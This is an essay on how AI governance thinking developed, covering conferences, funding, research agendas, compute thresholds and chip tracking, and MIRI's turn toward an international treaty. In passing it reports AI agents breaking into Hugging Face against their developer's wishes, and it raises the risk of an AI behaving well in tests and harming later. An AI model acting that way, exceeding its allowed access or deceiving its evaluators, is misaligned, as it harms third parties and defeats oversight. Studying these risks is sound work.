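### Bostrom's advice on collaboration

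Part of Chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers collaboration between rival projects. *Superintelligence 28*, a page from Katja Grace's online reading group, summarises its advice.

Bostrom thought rivals should start collaborating early, while nobody knows who will benefit most. For example, two countries might compete for a prize worth 100, each with a 50% chance of winning. If they agree to split it equally, each gets 50 for certain, the same as its average from competing. Once one country learns that its chance is 90%, it can expect 90 from competing and has much less reason to share.

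Early on, few people recognise the project as important enough to negotiate about. Bostrom therefore suggested starting with a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and in line with "widely shared ethical ideals". A government gives up very little by accepting this, but the principle includes no inspections or penalties. A government could also endorse it sincerely while believing that its own victory would be best for everyone.

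Bostrom also considered an international project, and thought it might need to be almost completely isolated from the rest of the world. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher whose comments Grace included, objected that many of Bostrom's proposals depended on AI being easy to improve once it reached a certain level. The book's advice on collaboration still applied mainly to a world with a fast takeoff.

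### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which volunteers had started in Boston in 2014, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded Skype and FLI and been a major donor to MIRI, helped to pay for it. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company. It also included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09.

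According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. On Sunday afternoon, Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were among the speakers on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Vinge and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. The organisers asked whether people could contain the resulting AI or make it Friendly.

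Law had its own session the next morning, with Google's general counsel on the panel. The main example was self-driving cars. If they halved the 32,000 annual US traffic deaths, the organisers wrote, carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. The session also covered military and financial systems. Law therefore came up mainly in connection with machines already on the way, while superintelligence was discussed mainly as a matter of design. Hibbard, who had wanted laws for superintelligence since at least 2003, is in the group photograph but is not among the speakers and panellists named in the programme.

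An open letter followed on 11 January. Its signatories argued that rapid progress made it timely to research how to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, FLI, 2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which had helped to organise the conference. The signatories included the president of the AAAI, the founders of DeepMind, Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky.

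In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, attributed the timing of this shift to deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data. It had brought fast progress in recognising images and speech after years of slow progress, and effects on society that had seemed far away suddenly looked pressing. He thought human-level AI was still at least decades off, and he wanted lawyers, economists and policymakers to use that time.

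A signature on such a letter was weak evidence of concern about superintelligence, because the text also covered much more ordinary problems. For this reason, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had questioned MIRI in 2013, was unsure whether the signatories thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching.

### The first grants

Musk gave FLI $10 million within two weeks of the conference, explaining that he agreed with leading AI researchers who had said safety was important. Most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015).

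FLI also invited proposals for centres on AI policy. Applicants could ask whether rules should be global or national, whether they should be compulsory, and whether someone should monitor software, hardware, projects or individuals. They were to judge each policy partly by whether anyone could verify and enforce it. FLI was now offering to fund a search for the kind of enforceable regulation that Yudkowsky had challenged Hibbard to name in 2003.

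Nearly 300 applicants asked the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for a total of about $100 million. On 1 July, FLI announced about $7 million for 37 teams in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It later put the first round at $6.5 million. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre to develop policies for governments and industry leaders. If the money lasted three years, it came to $500,000 a year, about half of the Future of Humanity Institute's 2013 budget.

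In his project summary, Bostrom wrote that unregulated AI development could be dangerous because of irresponsible governments and the technology itself. He compared AI to nuclear fission, where policy had followed the technology and left catastrophic risks. Because safety strategies might take decades to put in place, he thought people had to develop them before superintelligence became feasible. He took these long delays as a reason to begin the political work, whereas Yudkowsky had treated them in 2006 as a reason to prefer a local strategy.

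The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports that FHI was hiring policy analysts as well as computer scientists. Cecilia Tilli of FHI said that growing interest was "enabling policy analysts to engage in the field for the first time". Other grants paid for a study of liability for harm caused by autonomous systems, and a model of the routes to superintelligence that included government safety rules. But Bostrom's centre received only a little over a fifth of the money, and most of the other projects were technical.

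### A funder that thought regulation premature

Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives a practical reason. Musk's contribution to the round was limited to $6 million, in equal parts over three years, so shorter projects would have left some of it unspent. Open Philanthropy also wanted the round to go well because it was the first to invite mainstream academics into the subject, and a bad experience might put them off.

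In August 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* named two dangers: misuse of AI by governments or others, and loss of control over an AI with the wrong goals. Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that instability between states might be one of the most serious and least studied risks. But Open Philanthropy judged that "advocating for regulation would be premature" because the risks and policy options were poorly understood. It also worried that funding the field might bring unwise regulation. It guessed that the opposite was more likely, because careful study would make legislators less likely to regulate unnecessarily and more likely to act sensibly if they did regulate.

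The following year, Karnofsky made the subject a major priority in a post also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years somebody would develop AI that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution. He planned to spend more senior staff time on it than on any other cause. Musk had by then turned his attention to OpenAI, a new non-profit AI company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of comparable size.

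Karnofsky (2016) recalls first hearing these ideas in 2007, through people who introduced him to Yudkowsky's views, and finding them fascinating and fun to discuss. The main change by 2016 was in his view of whether anyone could do useful work in advance. He now saw technical problems that researchers could work on at once, and he felt, "preliminarily", that there was also useful policy analysis to do. He wanted policy experts to consider how governments and companies should react in different scenarios, and to work with AI researchers to identify signs that a particular scenario was becoming more likely.

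He did not want those experts to start by drafting laws. He thought regulation in 2016 would slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, and might drive research underground or abroad. He also thought that people he paid to think about the misuse of AI would have a reason to attract as much attention to it as possible, which could bring bad laws sooner. He was willing to fund institutions that might simply argue against regulation for the foreseeable future.

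This was a defensible judgement about the AI of 2016. Somebody would have to revisit it, and the analysts he wanted to fund were the people who could. But a legislature that waits for clear signs still needs years to pass a law and train inspectors, so the signs would have to come well before the law was needed.

Some of the first large gifts for governance came in 2017. In May, Open Philanthropy gave UCLA's law school $1,536,222 for a fellowship, research and meetings, according to its *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. In July it gave Yale $299,320 for Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. This paid for two full-time research assistants, among other things, according to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*. Open Philanthropy later gave Oxford £323,646 (about $430,000) so that Dafoe could continue his work at FHI. The three grants totalled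 nearly $2.3 million, more than Bostrom's centre had received two years earlier.

### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, in January 2017. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how its staff had reviewed reports on AI, collected opinions about how to manage it, and tried to distil these into principles. Bostrom spoke at the conference about how governance strategy affects the problem of controlling AI. Future of Humanity Institute staff reported that he and his co-authors had recently published on policy aims, openness and AI races.

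The result was the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles. It calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers, for AI to benefit as many people as possible, and for strict control of AIs that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. The last principle repeats Bostrom's 2014 common good principle almost word for word, but adds that superintelligence should not serve "one state or organization". The addition makes it harder for a country to claim that its own victory was for everyone's good.

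Under Principle 5, teams should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". But as in the 2013 race model, a team can still gain by cutting its precautions, even after signing. Signing could help if it reduced the enmity between teams. None of the principles includes a call for a treaty, a licence or a regulator.

More than 5,700 people have signed. The signatories committed themselves to very little that an outsider could check, though it would be unfair to expect competitors to agree on an enforcement system at one conference.

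### Dafoe and the new research field

Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale who studied the causes of war and peace, and an associate of FHI, where he was helping to build a group on AI politics and policy. His talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston (Dafoe (2017)) shows how he came to AI from that field. He reasoned that most deaths in war come from a few enormous wars, so a person who wants to prevent deaths should study those. He applied the same reasoning to AI. In a survey he had helped to run, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, possibly with human extinction.

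He also passed on a conjecture that making an AI safe may be not very hard if its builders have time to test the finished system, as drug companies test a drug, and almost impossible if they don't. If so, much depends on whether rivals give the builders that time, which is a question about companies and governments. Shulman and Armstrong had given a reason to doubt the conjecture in 2011, which was that an AI might behave well in tests and do harm once it became strong. But time to test would also help anyone looking for such behaviour, so the case for preventing a race doesn't depend on the conjecture being quite right.

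Dafoe said that a governing body should have a written constitution devoted to the common good, enough openness for the public to check that the body was following it, and a peaceful way to replace its leaders, though he did not propose such a body. He saw a conflict between legitimacy and power. Every country has a vote in the United Nations General Assembly, but the Assembly is not necessarily very effective, and powerful states or companies may reject even an ideal plan.

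In slides for a later talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe defined the governance problem as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" to make sure that people develop and use advanced AI well. A notice from Stanford's CISAC for a talk with the same title first lists questions about politics, including who the relevant actors are, what they want, and how they could avoid an international arms race. It then lists the question of which forms of global governance are possible. This order suited a field that had few answers, though a legislator would start with the question about forms of governance.

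These questions became a research agenda, which Dafoe first drafted in July 2017. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), the version dated 27 August 2018, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at FHI. The dangers Dafoe listed included unemployment, inequality, markets dominated by a few firms, stronger totalitarian states and instability between great powers. None of these requires a machine that takes over the world, and few had interested the early thinkers.

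Allan Dafoe told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that GovAI had "almost a dozen" people (80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). Its funders were Open Philanthropy, FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and its annual report still described the field as "in its infancy" (GovAI (2018)). Bostrom also began writing with the newcomers. *Public policy and superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020)) covers policy aims including efficiency, the allocation of benefits and the process to follow.

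### What moved them

Progress in AI came first. It persuaded established researchers to attend a conference in Puerto Rico and sign a letter, and their presence brought in money, as Musk said. Open Philanthropy had begun its investigation by trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists paid so little attention to the arguments, and paused when it learned that many would be at the conference. Nathan Labenz, who introduced Dafoe in 2017, remembered that seven to ten years earlier "only weirdos" had seemed willing to discuss the subject.

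But respectability helps explain why people funded work on AI risk, not why some of them funded governance. Someone could have signed the 2015 letter wanting only better engineering, and most of the first round of grants paid for engineering work.

The donors were also not fully independent of the early AI-risk circle. Tallinn had supported MIRI, Karnofsky had known its ideas since 2007, and Muehlhauser had left MIRI for GiveWell by August 2015. Open Philanthropy disclosed many such connections, and Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. The donors' money let FHI hire people it could not previously afford, but the decision to spend it on policy came partly from that circle, including Bostrom.

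At first, social scientists came to the field because of this money more than they helped attract it. Once there, they changed the research questions. Dafoe, who had given similar talks at political science workshops, reported that none of the PhD students there thought the subject was crazy, but that their discipline did not entirely support work on the future. An audience at Yale asked how he could study it empirically. His group's answers included surveys, measurements of different countries' capabilities, and mathematical models of races. A journal or a ministry could assess this work without accepting any theory of seed AI.

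The most important change for governance may have been in who was building AI. In 2000, Yudkowsky had planned for a team that would rent a supercomputer and work in secret until it finished. Dafoe later counted five or six AI companies among the ten most valuable firms in the world. He reported that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI were already asking what voting rule should decide how people control a superintelligence. Regulators can contact a company like Google far more easily than a team they don't know exists. This difference grew much larger as AI came to need more computing power.

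People could accept this without giving up the idea of a sudden jump. Open Philanthropy still thought in 2015 that progress might be surprisingly rapid, and the Asilomar signatories wanted strict controls on self-improving AI. But the expectation that the leading project would be small and secret had weakened.

### What the turn left out

Almost all of this was research, private discussion and advice. When someone asked Dafoe whether humanity should just not build such a dangerous technology, he replied that it might cure diseases such as Alzheimer's, and that stopping progress was "politically infeasible". He said governance was happening in the Partnership on AI, a private-sector body that had recently admitted non-profit groups including FHI, and he expected governments to become more involved later. He also said that much of the strategic thinking was not yet public.

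There were sensible reasons to prefer private work. Karnofsky feared that alarming publicity would lead to bad laws and make AI researchers hostile to the subject, when their goodwill was new and had made it respectable. But an organisation that needs the goodwill of the leading companies will find it awkward to ask for laws that restrict them. The Partnership on AI could encourage good behaviour among its members, but it was no substitute for the public agency Hibbard had wanted, which was meant to protect everyone else's interests.

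The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made one exception in 2015, when it published an open letter calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Thousands of scientists and others signed it, according to FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The people involved knew how to campaign in public, but in those years they campaigned about weapons that armies might soon use rather than superintelligence.

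FLI, which now has more than 35 full-time staff, has since become much more willing to do so. Its 2023 letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and collected more than 31,000 signatures. Its 2025 statement, which more than 106,000 people have signed, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. MIRI also came to support public measures, but by a separate route.

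Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has continued to fund policy research. GovAI became a separate organisation before FHI closed in 2024. In February 2025, GovAI received grants totalling $2,995,207, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, about ten times what Yale received for Dafoe's work in 2017.

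## How did the need for huge computing power change the case for governance?

By 2018 the new governance researchers had money and staff, but they still faced the old objection that if a few programmers with cheap machines could build a dangerous AI, no government could count on finding them. McGinnis had written that people could do AI research in a garage, and Hughes had thought that inspectors would have no facility to look for.

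The objection weakened as the most capable AIs came to need enormous amounts of "compute", the computing power used to train or run them. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. About 7,700 chips could do that in three months if each had a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at a third of it.

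Few organisations can afford the chips needed for so much computing power, and those that can are hard to hide. They also depend on a handful of suppliers. Governments could therefore detect, count and restrict the chips.

### From two graphics cards to thousands of chips

The modern boom in AI began on hardware that a hobbyist could buy. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky entered a neural network called AlexNet in an annual image-recognition contest. It was the first entry with an error rate below 25%, according to Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. They had trained it on two graphics cards in less than a week. In terms of hardware, this was close to the small-team scenario.

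OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute behind notable AI results had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, then every 3.4 months after that. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Chips had improved, but compute grew mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Later data gave a slower doubling time of about six months, which is still a fourfold increase every year.

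In 2018 the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy. Yudkowsky had imagined renting a supercomputer for a couple of million dollars in 2000, and a charity with a very rich donor could perhaps still have competed in 2018. The same analysis listed important results that had needed little compute. The Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, took only about fifteen times as much as AlexNet. A small team could still have the crucial idea, but getting the most out of it would soon cost far more than the team could afford.

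Hwang, a research affiliate at MIT, argued that this gave governments a way to control AI through hardware. Software and data are easy to copy and move, but a few companies make the chips, and governments can watch those companies. He called hardware "one tangible point of control", and expected export controls, trade policy and industrial policy all to play a part. But he warned that this control might not last. Researchers were looking for methods that learn from fewer examples, and anyone who feared losing access to chips would have a reason to speed up that search.

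Two years later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed why companies would keep spending. They measured a language model's "loss", roughly how badly it predicts the next word of a text. The loss fell smoothly as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, multiplying the compute by ten always cuts the loss by the same proportion. With an exponent of 0.05, for instance, the cut is about 11%, whether compute rises from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵.

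A company could now use scaling laws to predict much of what a larger budget would buy, although the laws predict a model's loss better than its particular skills, some of which seem to appear suddenly. Each further improvement cost ten times as much as the one before, so the number of leading competitors was bound to shrink.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

The fullest statement of the case was *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, GovAI, several universities and other institutes. It compared compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and gave four reasons for governments to concentrate on compute.

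- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 advanced chips uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the data centres that hold such clusters can be as large as several football fields. Only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023, by one estimate.
- It is excludable. The owner of a chip can refuse to let others use it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm, as the US government found when it tried to suppress cryptography in the 1970s.
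- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, but they can't measure talent in the same way.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres.

These reasons would have been as good in 2003 if AI had needed as many chips then. Hibbard had proposed a chip that shuts down if it is used in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. Sastry and colleagues discussed a similar scheme, in which a regulator would renew a digital licence on each chip from time to time, and a chip with an expired licence would slow down or stop. Several parties might also have to sign before a very large training run could start, just as some nuclear weapons need more than one person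 to unlock them.

Not all of them wanted governments to do these things. Chips that someone can switch off remotely are a target for hackers, reports on who is computing what could expose private or commercial secrets, and a government that allocates compute gains power over a large part of the economy. They recommended leaving ordinary computers and small clusters alone.

They also explained why a government should watch training instead of waiting to see how people use the finished AI. Training takes thousands of chips, but running one copy may take only a few dozen. Thieves can steal that copy, and the harm may spread far beyond the computer that runs it, for example if the AI designs a virus.

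### The first rules with compute thresholds

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated number used to train GPT-4. They also had to disclose the location and total computing power of any very large computing cluster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

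Under the European Union's AI Act, which is still in force, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold without full approval from Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes. This is useful because a fixed number soon goes out of date. In 2003, Hibbard drafted a threshold of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole machine, and a single AI chip now reaches that speed.

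Both rules mainly produced information and tests, and neither banned anyone from training a model. Some proposals for international agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which set limits. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate it from 10²². Two others would ban it only above 10²⁷. Training GPT-4 would be illegal under the strictest limit, but it used only a fiftieth of the computation the other two would allow. About four of the chips described earlier could perform 10²² FLOP in three months, so a rule that starts there would cover many university laboratories.

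### How fast the thresholds erode

A threshold works only if dangerous AIs need more compute than it allows, and the amount they need keeps falling as people find better methods. In an early example, OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* reported that the Transformer surpassed an older translation program with 61 times less training compute three years later, nearly a fourfold improvement a year.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling vary widely for recent models. Work on models from 2012 to 2023 found that it fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar estimates, threefold and fourfold. But Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability and reached a central estimate of sixfold a year.

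They assumed that a model's ability, *C*, rises with the logarithm of its training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, reaching the same ability takes e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. They found *k* = 0.168 and Δ*b* = 0.297, which gives e^1.77, or about 6 times less compute each year. Because *k* is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the result a lot. They could estimate *k* from only three families of models, and the resulting range was 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 would mean that methods were not improving at all.

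MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at models from 2023 to 2025 and found a fall of 16 to 60 times a year. It forecast a fall of 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. One commenter on its LessWrong copy thought that this was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the tests, but also thought that 3 was too low.

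The table below shows how long it would take for the computing power needed to train a model as capable as GPT-4 to fall from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the strictest proposed ban.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source of the figure | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of MIRI's forecast | 4.3 years |
| 3 times | Data from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 1.7 years |
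| 20 times | MIRI's forecast | 1 year |
| 60 times | MIRI's high estimate for 2023–2025 | 9 months |

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If the computing power needed to match it fell threefold a year, developers could have matched it with 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2025. With a sixfold fall each year, they could have done so by the end of 2024.

If a dangerous AI would need 10²⁵ FLOP today, that would take about 3,900 chips running for three months. After five years of threefold yearly improvement, sixteen chips would be enough, or just one if the yearly improvement were sixfold. This assumes that the gains continue and that they are as large in small projects as in large ones, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test. If both assumptions hold, a fixed threshold will work for only a few years.

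Sastry and colleagues replied that much depends on whether a government cares about a fixed level of ability or about the most capable models. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls over time, while the compute used for the leading models has kept rising. A regulator can therefore keep monitoring the leading developers, whose stronger AIs might help defend against the weaker ones that spread later. This is reassuring if defence keeps up with attack, but not if a single AI at the fixed level can cause an irreversible catastrophe.

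Developers can also improve an AI without crossing the compute threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they can train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation) or briefly train an existing model further, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. They can also let a finished model work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing thresholds impose no duties on this use, known as inference, and concluded that they help identify models to examine but do not govern what happens afterwards. The AI researcher Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and danger is so uncertain.

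Publication makes this harder still, because anybody can run a model once its developer releases its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models for a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. That result comes from benchmark tests, and small models may do better on those than in real work. Even so, a government that learns of a dangerous ability only when the leading company has it may have about a year before people can run something similar at home.

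### Tracking the chips

Proposals made in 2025 would control the chips themselves more tightly. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate that May, would require a way to confirm the location of advanced chips after export, because smugglers were evading American export controls. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement that would go much further, summarised in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI. States would ban training above a limit, gather all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let other states check that they were complying.

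Barnett thought that new chips would be easier to track than existing ones, because so few factories make chips. Smuggled chips have no paperwork, some states would refuse to cooperate, and armies may not let foreign inspectors into their data centres. If states didn't trust the monitoring equipment, they might have to switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power was off. They would then also lose the benefits of AIs that everyone considered safe.

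Restricting research would be more intrusive. Inspectors might interview scientists regularly about their work, and a scientist could move to a country outside the agreement. But Barnett argued that some limit on research would be necessary for a pause of more than a few months, because better methods would otherwise make the threshold ineffective. Yudkowsky's earlier doubt about whether a court could check compliance applies much more to restrictions on research than to a limit on chips.

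Barnett saw little hope of taking back a dangerous model once somebody had trained it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, made the other proposal, which was deterrence. It suggested that states could discourage one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close, first by cyberattack and if necessary by striking data centres. Katzke and Futerman had described such attacks as a danger of racing, but this proposal relies on the threat of them to keep the peace. Deterrence also depends on training needing a lot of compute, since a state can threaten only the projects it can find. Nobody would notice sixteen chips, so if the compute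 needed for training keeps falling, deterrence will fail along with the thresholds. Before then, a state might mistake a data centre that only runs existing AIs for one that is training a new one, and attack it.

### Yudkowsky's six assumptions in 2026

More than twenty years of evidence now bears on the six assumptions about regulation that Yudkowsky rejected in his reply to Hibbard in 2003.

Yudkowsky denied that AIs are just tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. Most people do use AI as a tool, and companies charge for it by the amount of text it produces. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An issue of Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* called the attack accidental, which would mean nobody had asked for it. The attack was far from a world takeover, but he seems right that such systems are more than tools.

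Yudkowsky also rejected the assumption that an AI's power is proportional to its computing resources and that everyone has much the same theory. He was right that the relationship isn't proportional, since ability rises with the logarithm of compute, but compute has mattered far more than his early plans allowed. By Ho and colleagues' figures, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of ability a year, and the leading models have gained 0.55, so ideas account for roughly half of the progress. But those ideas have spread quickly, and the leading companies all build on similar neural networks. The assumption was closer to the truth than he thought.

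His warning about brute force, "given truly insane amounts of computing power", was one of his best predictions. The computer scientist Rich Sutton later argued that simple methods with more compute had repeatedly beaten programs that relied on researchers' own knowledge, and Kaplan and colleagues' measurements support this. Twenty years later, the warning describes the industry that compute thresholds are meant to cover.

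So far the evidence supports the assumption he disputed, that there would be no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering, so one project doesn't seem to have left the rest behind. The pace of progress nearly doubled from about April 2024, but people can still plot the rise on a chart.

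This does not refute Yudkowsky, because he was talking about an AI that could rapidly improve itself. He told Hibbard that he was not worried about other powerful programs and might write them off as "ordinary politics". AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Barnett warned that a model able to automate AI research could quickly improve methods just by running, with no large new training run to detect. Such a model would be close to a seed AI, and the compute thresholds would miss it. Until that happens, AI development looks more like the gradual process Hibbard described, and the regulation that Yudkowsky considered pointless has had time to begin.

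Yudkowsky was right that AI morality is not easy. Modern chatbots usually understand what people want far better than his example of tiny smiling mannequins would suggest, which counts a little in Hibbard's favour. But a chatbot can understand a request without reliably caring about the person who made it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI did not want them to.

He again looks right that government workers can't inspect a design and tell if it is safe. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, and even its makers can't read its goals from them. Regulators have had to look for things they can measure, such as compute and performance on tests. A limit on training compute partly answers Yudkowsky's challenge to name one enforceable regulation, because it is specific and a government can enforce it while there are few chips and the factories are known. But it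 improves the chances of a safe outcome only if people use the extra time it gives them, or if the rules for projects above the limit are good.

The remaining assumption was that officials could identify choices that matter to the public, and that society would gain more by controlling those choices than it lost by overruling abler people. Compute gives officials at least one such choice to control, the size of a training run, although, as Hooker pointed out, size is only loosely related to danger. Governments and companies have since fought over chips, markets and military advantage, which counts against Yudkowsky's claim that there was "nothing to fight over". Hibbard was closer with his $5 billion computers, since a large data centre could cost several billion dollars by 2024.

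How much society loses when officials overrule more capable people depends on what those people know. If the leading companies took the lead mostly by using more computing power and cannot explain their own systems, officials who slow them down sacrifice less of the expertise that Yudkowsky was trying to protect.

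## Why did the founders of the build-it-first plan come to ask for a treaty?

While Open Philanthropy and FHI were hiring policy researchers, MIRI still hoped that one careful team would build advanced AI first. MIRI turned to governments only in 2023, and for a different reason. Many people who took up governance after 2014 had become less sure that a small, secret project would suddenly win. Yudkowsky and his colleagues still thought that a single unsafe project could kill everyone, but they had stopped believing that a careful one would finish first.

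### The careful project of 2017

In a December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good outcome to how the world might get there safely. People would need a long, stable period to work out what future they wanted. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", when any group might build a catastrophic AI. This would take some powerful new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get it in time was to use an AI that could do a small set of science and engineering tasks. The idea is close to the pivotal act that Critch later objected to.

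MIRI wanted this AI to have only the abilities those tasks required, because each extra ability would make it harder to align. The project that built it would need tight secrecy, trustworthy leaders and a long enough lead over competitors to spend time on safety. Its staff would also have to know which part of the system was solving which problem. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions.

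Some readers took this for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that the list described what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen" if things went well. MIRI itself was not trying to develop AGI, but wanted to help whoever did to choose designs that people could understand. In 2013 Yudkowsky had summed up the mission as "just go do it", so this was a retreat, and a sensible one for an organisation that spent about $1.9 million in 2017.

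MIRI's outreach in 2017 hardly involved governments. According to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it mainly approached OpenAI, DeepMind, other safety researchers and funders. Its staff now thought AGI was somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035. They reasoned that this would leave less time for new competitors to appear, so the existing laboratories mattered more. It would also leave less time to pass laws, which may have made politics look even less promising.

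### Giving up on winning

In December 2020 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and late in 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy, "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. He claimed that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

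A year later the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the pause would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by international agreement. He also wrote that nuclear-armed countries should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such runs.

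In January 2024, MIRI explained why it was now putting policy and public communication ahead of research (MIRI, 2024). Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution, because the difficulties of a worldwide agreement were so obvious. It had since lost hope in the technical work and become a little more hopeful about politics.

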